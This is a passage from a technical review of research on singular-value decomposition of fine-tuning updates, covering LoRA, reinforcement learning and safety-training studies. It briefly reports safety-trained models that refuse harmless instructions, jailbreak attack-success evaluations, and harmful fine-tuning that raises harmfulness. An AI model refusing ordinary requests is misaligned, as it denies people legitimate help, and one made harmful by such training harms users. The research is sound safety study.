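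The size of the update could again be the reason. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, on-policy distillation produced an update about 146 times as large as reinforcement learning. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, on-policy distillation produced a smaller update than the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher from the same starting model. The student in that experiment was already a reasoning model, while Cai and colleagues' student was a base model with more to learn.

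The JustRL pair, one of the 13, would be a good test of this explanation. JustRL was trained with reinforcement learning, and its update norm of 0.50% is close to the 0.72% of one of the SFT models, but its stable rank is only 12.35. If its top 1% works well, a large update is not a problem in itself.

### What the strongest component leaves out

Most of these tests measure mathematical reasoning, so they could miss damage to other abilities. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* reports two experiments that look for such damage.

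The first experiment truncates the update every ten steps during GRPO training. For each matrix, it keeps only the component of the accumulated change that has the largest singular value, adds that component to the original weights and continues training. The experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a number puzzle and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K.

This procedure gave clearly lower rewards during training than ordinary GRPO, but only slightly lower accuracy on test questions. The paper attributes this to "implicit reward overfitting", in which the other components raise the reward on the training questions without helping much on new ones. This is plausible, but the cut also interrupts learning every ten steps, which could lower the rewards in the steps that follow. Scoring both final models on the training questions, with the same settings as on the test questions, would test for overfitting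 more directly.

The experiment also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' head-only training failed. They kept 16 components after each step, yet here the model still learns well when only one is kept after every ten steps. The difference is that full-parameter training can change any weight after a cut, while a cut LoRA adapter may have few usable slots left.

The second experiment makes a single norm-matched cut after training, then tests instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench). Each cell gives the score with the full update and then the score with the strongest component alone.

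| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

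For the four Qwen-based models, 15 of the 16 scores fall, usually by three to seven points. Many of the falls are only slightly larger than the stated uncertainty of one or two points per score, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. The paper concludes that the weaker components preserve general abilities. (Its closing section attributes this role to the strongest component, apparently by mistake.)

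The base model already had these abilities, so the conclusion needs some care. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which seems to be the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 78.7 on IFEval, 74.6 on MMLU and 78.3 on SafetyBench. The strongest component alone lowers these scores by 3.5 to 5.1 points, while the full update lowers them by less than one point. The weaker components may correct harm done by the strongest one, as the tail may have done in Zhang and colleagues' adapters. The harm may instead come from the amplification used to match norms. Repeating the test without norm matching would distinguish between these explanations.

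Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 is an exception, with large improvements in knowledge and safety after the cut. Its developer used SFT before and after GRPO, and the paper suggests that SFT made the model forget abilities that the cut partly restored. The same kind of cut disabled the two SFT models. The difference may be partly due to the tests, since solving an AIME problem can take thousands of tokens of coherent reasoning, while a multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter. There are no mathematics scores for the cut Llama model, so it may have lost its reasoning ability too.

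### Why did the DPO head fail?

In the plug-in test, the strongest 16 of 64 components lowered the DPO models' in-distribution accuracy far below that of the base model. The reinforcement learning results seem to contradict this, but the experiments differ in many ways.

Norm matching is probably not the main reason. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, it made the strongest component about five times as strong. If Zhang and colleagues' heads had about 90% of the squared norm, norm matching would have strengthened them by only about 5%, which is unlikely to raise accuracy from 0.007 to 0.226.

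The training objective is a more plausible reason. Cai and colleagues' DPO model also lost accuracy when they truncated its update, even though they used norm matching, full-parameter training and an eight-billion-parameter model. With half of the update's components kept, the model was still about 12% less accurate than the full model. This suggests that weaker components matter more after DPO than after reinforcement learning, at least on these datasets.

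But the outcome depends on more than the objective. Li and colleagues found that the three strongest components of a LoRA adapter trained with supervised learning did better than all 16 together, without any norm matching. In the audits of hidden habits, how well truncation worked depended strongly on whether the adapters were trained on documents or transcripts, although they all had the same rank.

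The results also depend heavily on the test questions. The head of Zhang and colleagues' Run-Deliberate adapter, used alone, reached 99% of the full adapter's accuracy on TRAP but only 12% on the standard in-distribution test. Its score on Cai and colleagues' measure would therefore depend greatly on which test was used.

The results may differ partly because training can either teach a model something new or make it use an ability it already has. Cai and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning does the second. They had a model with only the strongest components of the update write the first 20 tokens of each answer, and the base model write the rest. The base model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. If a better first sentence produces most of the gain, a single direction per matrix could plausibly be enough. Zhang and colleagues' tasks may require more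 new learning, particularly if their base model has only half a billion parameters. Missing answer markers may also have lowered their scores.

To separate these factors, one could train the same base model on the same questions with DPO and GRPO, using LoRA and full-parameter training for each. Cutting each of the four updates with and without norm matching would give eight results. Repeating this at two model sizes would show whether size matters too.

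### How LoRA and full-parameter updates differ

LoRA and full-parameter training can produce different singular directions even when they reach similar accuracy. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues decomposed the whole fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, instead of the update alone, and compared its strongest singular directions with those of the base matrix W₀. After LoRA, some of the strong directions were unlike any in W₀. The researchers called these intruder dimensions and found none after full-parameter training. Weakening the intruder dimensions made the model forget less of its original training, with little loss on the new task.

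An intruder dimension is usually a mixture of many existing directions. In a 4,096-dimensional model, for example, a direction composed equally of all 4,096 singular directions of the base matrix has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. Whether such a direction becomes an intruder depends on its strength. If the largest singular value of the base matrix is 10, the direction will dominate the new matrix when the update adds it with a strength of 20, but will hardly affect the strongest directions at a strength of 0.1.

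The head of an update, its strongest component, is therefore an intruder dimension only if it is strong compared with W₀ and differs from the singular directions of W₀. Comparing the singular directions of W₀ and W₀ + ΔW would show whether the heads in Zhang and colleagues' adapters are intruders. If they are, that might help explain why the heads do so much harm when loaded alone.

The full-parameter updates in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* are mostly too small to produce strong new directions (intruders). On-policy distillation changed the singular values of a typical matrix by about 0.0014%, and SFT changed them by 0.018%. The earlier offline distillation that created the starting model changed them by about 3%. These figures do not measure how far the singular vectors rotated, so they are only indirect evidence about intruders.

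The same paper found that the visible changes from on-policy distillation tend to avoid the positions where the base matrix's strongest components have their largest entries. Only 4.98% of the changes fell in the top 10% of positions by this measure, about half the share expected by chance, compared with 8.76% for SFT. The changes were also concentrated among the smallest weights, but this is partly because the paper compares weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that represents small numbers more finely than large ones, so smaller weights can register smaller changes. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 is rounded away and a change of 0.00007 becomes 0.00012.

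This rounding may also make the tails of full-parameter updates seem less useful. After on-policy distillation, 82.4% of the weights were unchanged in BF16, and the rest had changed by whole BF16 steps. Some of the tail may therefore be rounding error, which is harmless to delete. A LoRA adapter stores its update separately from the base weights, so its tail does not contain this error.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* compares a rank-1 LoRA adapter, trained with GRPO, with the strongest component of a full-parameter update. The two updates' output directions were consistently closer to each other than their input directions were. This suggests that the two methods are more alike in how they change a matrix's output than in which inputs trigger the change.

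The paper also reports almost no similarity between the two updates as whole matrices, but its printed formula cannot support this. The formula takes the norm of the entry-by-entry products, whereas cosine similarity uses their sum. As a result, it gives 0.5 instead of 1 for two identical 2 × 2 matrices of ones, and nearly zero for two identical large matrices with entries of similar size.

The paper argues mathematically that the strongest component matters because each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient. This is true of each token's contribution, but it applies to SFT as well, and a sum of rank-1 matrices can have any rank. The argument therefore cannot explain why the same cut affects reinforcement learning and SFT so differently.

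### Results by training regime

All updates in this table except those in the first row come from full-parameter training. "Matched" means the retained components were rescaled to the norm of the full update.

| Regime | Model | Components kept | Norm | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA | Not named | 16 of 64 | Own strength | In-distribution accuracy far below the base model's | Zhang and colleagues |
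| DPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | Strongest one | Matched | 62.25% of the full model's accuracy on MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues |
| SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Strongest one | Matched | 2.5% of the full model's accuracy on MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (self-play) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Strongest one | Matched | 62% of poker games won, against 65% with the full update | Cai and colleagues |
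| On-policy distillation | Qwen3-8B-Base | Strongest one | Matched | 56.4% of the full model's accuracy on MATH-500 | Cai and colleagues |
| On-policy distillation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Top 1% | Matched | 120% and 115% of the gain on AIME 2024 and 2025 | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Top 1% | Matched | Below 2% accuracy on both AIME tests | *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* |
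| GRPO, cut every ten steps | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Strongest one | Not specified | Lower training reward, slightly lower test accuracy | *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* |
| Reinforcement learning, cut once | Four Qwen-based models | Strongest one | Matched | Lower scores in 15 of 16 tests of general abilities | *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* |

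## Are singular components the right units of behaviour?

SVD orders components by size and keeps their directions at right angles, but neither rule is based on what the model does. A behaviour may depend on a small change to the weights, and two behaviours may use overlapping directions. SVD also uses only the weights, so the components don't depend on which inputs the model receives.

### Two behaviours in one component

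Suppose training adds two behaviours to a 2 × 2 matrix, each with a strength of 1. The first responds to inputs along (1, 0) and writes its output in the same direction. The second does the same with (0.6, 0.8). The update is their sum, [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

SVD splits this update into a component of strength 1.6 along (2, 1)/√5 and a component of strength 0.4 along (1, −2)/√5. The stronger one points along the sum of the two behaviours' directions and the weaker one along their difference. Deleting the stronger component removes 94% of the matrix's response along each behaviour's direction, and deleting the weaker one removes the other 6%, so neither deletion affects one behaviour more than the other.

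Nearly perpendicular behaviours can have the same problem. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the strengths would be 1.01 and 0.99, but the components would still point along the sum and difference of the two directions. SVD separates the behaviours well only if they are nearly perpendicular and differ clearly in strength.

Real networks may contain many such overlaps. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) summarises, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If training changes more than 64 of them in one matrix, some components of a rank-64 adapter must combine several features.

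### Size and importance

A small change along a sensitive direction can matter more than a large change along an insensitive one. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for this. It writes the whole change that training made to the weights as a sum of steps along perpendicular directions, chosen by how sharply the model's behaviour varies along each. If a step has length c and the behavioural loss has curvature λ in that direction, removing the step raises the loss by about

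½λc².

A step of length 3 with a curvature of 0.01 contributes 0.045. A step of length 0.5 with a curvature of 2 is a sixth as long but contributes 0.25, more than five times as much. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and it still uses perpendicular directions, so it accounts for size but not overlap.

Ordering components by size can still be useful. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) deletes the smaller components of fine-tuning updates and reports that models then rely less on shortcuts (misleading cues in the training data) while keeping their accuracy on the task. The strength of these updates was spread over many components, so the shortcut was more than a tiny part of them. The paper infers from the effect of these deletions that inputs relevant to the task lie mainly along the strongest input directions, and shortcut inputs along the weakest. This is plausible, but the evidence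 is indirect. Projecting both kinds of input onto those directions would test it directly.

### Weighting components by the inputs

Even a very strong component has no effect on inputs perpendicular to its input direction. More generally, as *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out, a LoRA adapter gives the same output for any two inputs that its input-side matrix maps to the same vector.

Activation-weighted decomposition takes the inputs into account. It runs the model on sample data, collects the vectors that reach a matrix as the columns of X, and finds the matrix M of rank k that best preserves the update's outputs:

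minimise ‖ΔWX − MX‖_F.

The solution is M = U_kU_kᵀΔW, where the columns of U_k are the k strongest output directions of ΔWX. In the running example, ΔW = [[3, 0], [4, 5]]. If all the sample inputs lie along (1, 0), their outputs lie along (3, 4), and the weighted head of rank 1 is [[3, 2.4], [4, 3.2]].

| Input | Output of the full update | Output of the ordinary head | Output of the weighted head |
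|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the sample | (3, 4) | (1.5, 4.5) | (3, 4) |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | (0, 5) | (1.5, 4.5) | (2.4, 3.2) |

The weighted head has a squared error of 0 on the sampled input and 9 on the other input, while the ordinary head has a squared error of 2.5 on both. The choice of sample data therefore affects which components appear important.

CorDA, described in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), uses a related decomposition to initialise a new adapter. It multiplies the pretrained weights by the covariance of the inputs, which favours common input directions more than the formula above does. If the inputs' mean square is nine times as large along one direction as along another, the formula above gives the first direction three times the weight, while CorDA gives it nine times. *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026) estimates the covariance for a 4,096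 × 4,096 attention matrix from the tokens of 2,048 prompts and their responses.

Weighting does not remove the objection about overlap, because the output directions are still perpendicular.

### Singular vectors selected for safety

Whether a behaviour can have its own directions is a matter of dispute in research on safety training. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, claim to have found singular vectors that contribute only to safety. They decompose the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself rather than an adapter's update, and choose vectors in three steps:

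1. Find the 128 main output directions of each matrix on safety data, using the activation-weighted method. Do the same on ordinary instructions.
2. For each singular output direction of the weights, calculate how much of its squared length lies in the safety directions and how much in the ordinary ones.
3. Subtract the second share from the first, and select the directions with the largest differences.

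A direction with a share of 0.7 for safety and 0.6 for other tasks scores 0.1, while one with shares of 0.3 and 0.05 scores 0.25. The subtraction therefore gives higher scores to directions that matter more for safety than for other tasks, but a direction can still score well if its second share is above zero.

Gu and colleagues then train safety adapters that start from the selected vectors with all strengths at zero. The table shows results for a training method called ReFAT. Attack success is the average over 200 harmful requests, asked plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak prompt, which are designed to get around a model's refusal. Utility is the average over four tests of ordinary abilities.

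| Starting point of the adapter | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 21.1% | 82.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 |
| Strongest singular vectors | 10.5% | 81.4 |
| Largest safety share | 10.6% | 81.3 |
| Largest difference | 9.7% | 82.2 |

The selected vectors give the best result in both columns, but their advantage over random ones is small. The difference in attack success is 0.9 points, or about 13 of 1,400 tests, which could be chance. With another training method, CAT, utility rose from 56.6 with ordinary LoRA to 76.8 with the selected vectors and 76.4 with random ones. So starting from any singular vectors of the model seems to help, and choosing them for safety adds a little. (For CAT, the printed attack rates for random and strongest vectors are identical in all seven columns, which suggests a copying error.)

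The experiment also tests the claim only indirectly. It shows that the selected vectors are a good place to start training, but training can apparently change their directions, because the adapter has as many trainable parameters as an ordinary one. Deleting the selected vectors from the model would be a more direct test. If they contribute only to safety, harmful compliance should rise and utility should stay the same.

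When Gu and colleagues added a second set of harmful prompts to the safety data, an average of only 60% of the top vectors stayed the same. Training from the new selection worked about as well, with 9.9% attack success and a utility of 81.8, so different selections can evidently serve the same purpose.

### Safety updates that avoid the model's main directions

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses and no ordinary data. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA reduced attack success on one benchmark from 18.3% to 0.45%, and the MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full-parameter training reduced attack success to 0.05%, but MMLU fell to 9.3%. That is far below chance, so this model was probably refusing to answer questions rather than answering them incorrectly. Mou and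 colleagues found that models like this one often refuse harmless instructions.

They explain LoRA's advantage geometrically. For each matrix, they took the eight strongest input directions of the update and the eight strongest of the original weights, calculated all 64 cosines between the two sets, and recorded the largest. In the five matrices where this maximum was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-parameter training. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate subspace that does not interfere with the model's other abilities.

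The low figure for LoRA is partly expected, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In a 4,096-dimensional model, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Comparing eight directions with eight others in each of 224 matrices gives over 14,000 cosines, and the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. LoRA's input directions are combinations of the rows of A, which start as random numbers. They may be nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions only because training has not moved them far, whatever the adapter learned. Measuring the same cosines for an untrained A would show how much of the effect comes from training.

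Adapters for finance and programming had higher similarities and did more harm to general abilities, so training seems to affect the measure, though this compares only three adapters.

The comparison also covers only the eight strongest directions of the original weights, so it can miss overlap with weaker ones. If W₀ is [[3, 0], [0, 2]], an update with the input direction (0, 1) is perpendicular to the strongest direction of W₀ but identical to the second. When W₀ has full rank, as weight matrices typically do, its input directions span the whole input space, so every update overlaps with at least one of them.

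Even perpendicular input directions do not guarantee separate functions. Suppose the original weights output x₁ for an input (x₁, x₂), and the update adds −x₂ to the same output. The original weights and the update have perpendicular input directions, but on the input (1, 1) the update cancels the original output.

Mou and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal vectors are better evidence of separation. Although the LoRA updates had larger norms in most layers, LoRA refusal training changed these vectors less than full-parameter training did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. This shows directly that the adapter acts mainly on the intended inputs, whether or not its directions are special.

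### Directions that amplify safe and harmful training alike

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the leading directions of a safety update affect safety specifically. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model (the version trained to be helpful and harmless) and took the strongest output directions of the difference. They repeated the analysis with models they had trained only for safety.

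Next, they trained the aligned models further on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They projected each new update onto the directions from the first step, which restricted its output to those directions. As controls, they used singular directions drawn at random from the same difference, and directions from a random matrix. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on the mixture. A second model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

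| Part of the new update kept | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Strongest half of the directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Half the directions of a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

All three halves keep a similar share of the update's squared norm, but the strongest directions preserve more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm. Removing them reduces both. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along the leading directions of a safety update has a large effect, good or bad.

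The evidence that these directions are especially powerful is modest. The accuracy differences in the table are only two or three points, and on Qwen2.5-7B all three choices scored within one point of each other. The evidence against using them as a filter is stronger, because none of the projections removed harm without also reducing mathematical ability.

For the aligned models, the leading directions of the mathematics update overlapped most with those of the harmful update, and the harmful update overlapped less with the alignment update. One would expect the reverse if safety had its own subspace. However, the mathematics and harmful updates both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. A shared starting point could increase the overlap regardless of what the models learned.

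In a similar comparison of activations, harmful and harmless prompts had largely the same leading directions. The two groups could still be linearly separable. Suppose harmful prompts give the vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups have 99% of their squared length along (1, 0), so their leading directions are identical, but the sign of the second number separates them.

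### Do the three safety studies conflict?

| | What they decompose | Directions compared | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The weights of an aligned model | Output directions, selected by a safety score | Training an adapter that starts from them |
| Mou and colleagues | A safety update and the original weights | The eight strongest input directions of each | Comparing LoRA with full-parameter training |
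| Ponkshe and colleagues | An alignment or safety update | The strongest output directions | Restricting later updates to them, or removing them |

The results are compatible because the three papers measure different things. A safety update can respond to input directions that the original weights use little and still change outputs along the same directions as mathematical training does. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections are the closest test of whether deleting singular components can remove a behaviour, and the result was negative for directions ranked by size.

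Directions selected by the difference between two behaviours might do better. One could apply Gu and colleagues' score to an adapter's components, delete those with the highest scores, and measure both safety and utility. This would test their selection method with the kind of intervention needed to address the dispute.

### Splitting by what all inputs share

The split in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* between a constant part and a remainder that varies with the input does not use singular directions at all. The constant, or shared, part is the update applied to the average input μ. In terms of singular components, it is

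ΔWμ = σ₁(v₁ᵀμ)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀμ)u₂ + …,

so it usually draws on all of them. In the running example with μ = (1, 0), the shared part is (3, 4). The head contributes (1.5, 4.5) and the tail (1.5, −0.5). A split between head and tail would cut straight through it.

The table gives the share of the full adapter's gain that each version kept, averaged over 18 models.

| What the adapter learned | Shared part alone | Shared part removed |
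|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four traits, such as answering in a given language | 88% | 33% |
| Three transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| Two arbitrary mappings, a letter cipher and a word table | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, either part alone gives most of the gain, so the two are partly interchangeable. But in Zhang and colleagues' adapters, neither the head nor the tail alone reproduced the trained behaviour. The 61% left after removing the shared part also depends on the removal method, since two other methods left 84% and 75%. So the shared part is nearly sufficient on these tasks, but there is little evidence that it is necessary.

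On the tasks, the changes that a trained adapter made to the model's internal vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with their mean. An adapter with random weights reached 0.84, so most of this alignment comes from the similarity of the inputs rather than from what the adapter learned.

The direction does depend on training. A separately trained "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector at each layer, had an average cosine of 0.64 with the LoRA adapter's shared change, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The shift adapter also reached the same average accuracy as a rank-8 LoRA adapter (0.746 against 0.745), while the models without adapters reached 0.620. This is good evidence that adding a fixed vector can produce most of LoRA's accuracy gain on these tasks. However, all 17 tasks have labelled answers, and part of the gain may come from learning the expected kind of answer, which is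 the same for every input.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when a weight change can act like a shift in activations. A small weight change in a feed-forward block has nearly the same effect as a shift, but a shift can reproduce a change to the down-projection matrix only if it is applied after the block. These shifts may vary with the input, so the result does not imply that a fixed vector is always enough.

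A singular component of a weight update and a direction in activation space are not interchangeable in general. For example, if a block computes x + ReLU(x), the ReLU term is zero at x = −2, so changing the weight on that term has no effect there, but rescaling the whole output changes the result.

### Selecting directions by their measured effect

Sato and colleagues rank an adapter's output directions by how accuracy changes when they delete each one. They then keep only the highest-ranked directions across all the adapted matrices and compare them with a random set of the same size. The table shows accuracy with 32 directions kept.

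| Test and model | 32 highest-ranked | 32 random |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.553 | 0.320 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 0.586 | 0.482 |
| MathQA, Qwen | 0.504 | 0.162 |
| MathQA, Llama | 0.438 | 0.420 |

The ranking clearly works on Qwen, where the random sets improve little or not at all on the base scores of 0.324 and 0.109. It matters less on Llama, particularly on MathQA, another set of mathematics questions. Deleting the most important single direction lowers the GSM8K score by 14.3 points on Qwen but by only 0.8 points, or two of 256 questions, on Llama.

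Accuracy may miss part of a direction's effect. On MathQA with Llama, the most damaging deletion lowers the score by about eight questions, but Sato and colleagues count an average of 48.5 "flips", which appear to be changed answers. The reported drop is also the largest of many noisy measurements of test accuracy, so it is probably an overestimate. Retesting the chosen directions on new questions would correct for this.

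In another experiment, they kept two, four or eight directions in each matrix and continued training. Keeping two or four gave the best score in all 12 cases, and they take this as evidence that the useful update is concentrated in very few directions. For GSM8K on Qwen, though, the scores were 0.555, 0.549 and 0.535, which are too close to tell apart with 256 questions and two seeds. The further training also means the model could relearn what it lost when the other directions were removed.

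Sato and colleagues take their directions from the columns of B rather than from an SVD of the whole update. They got mixed results when they rotated these directions within their span, and they do not claim that any particular set of axes is special. Their evidence therefore supports treating a small group of directions as a unit more than it supports treating each direction as a separate unit.

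### Four tests for a unit of behaviour

An experimenter who calls a component a unit of some behaviour should be able to show that the behaviour depends on the component, that the component produces the behaviour and does little else, and that the component reappears when training is repeated with another random seed.

| Criterion | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Delete the component from the full adapter and see whether the behaviour disappears | Delete a random part of the adapter with the same strength |
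| Sufficiency | Load the component alone at several strengths and see whether the behaviour appears | Load a random part with the same strength |
| Specificity | Measure other behaviours in both experiments | Use other components that change the target behaviour equally |
| Stability | Train again with new seeds and look for a component with the same direction and effect | Calculate the similarity expected between random directions |

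Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests because the effects of an adapter's parts may not sum to the effect of the whole. A component can fail the necessity test because another part of the adapter duplicates it, as on the 17 tasks above. Deleting both parts together would reveal the duplication. Sufficiency can depend on how the model was trained. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, the leading components reproduced the gain from on-policy distillation but disabled a model trained with SFT.

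Much of the evidence is weakest on specificity, because many experiments measure only the behaviour of interest. If Ponkshe and colleagues had measured only harmfulness, the directions they tested would have looked like safety directions, but the mathematics scores showed that the effect was more general.

When the singular values are positive and all different, the singular directions change smoothly with the matrix, a fact that *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) uses in a proof. But this applies only to small changes in a matrix, and a new training run may produce a very different one. Hu and colleagues found substantial overlap between their two adapters only in the top direction.

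Training with two different seeds may also produce different directions with the same effect, so the comparison should include behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* did this for shift adapters by training the same behaviour with different seeds and testing points on the straight line between the resulting vectors. The worst point on the line kept a median of 99% of the gain. To test singular components, one could match the components of two adapters trained on the same data, exchange them one at a time, and check whether each adapter still behaves as before. A component that failed this test could still be useful for editing its own adapter, but one could not expect to find it in another.
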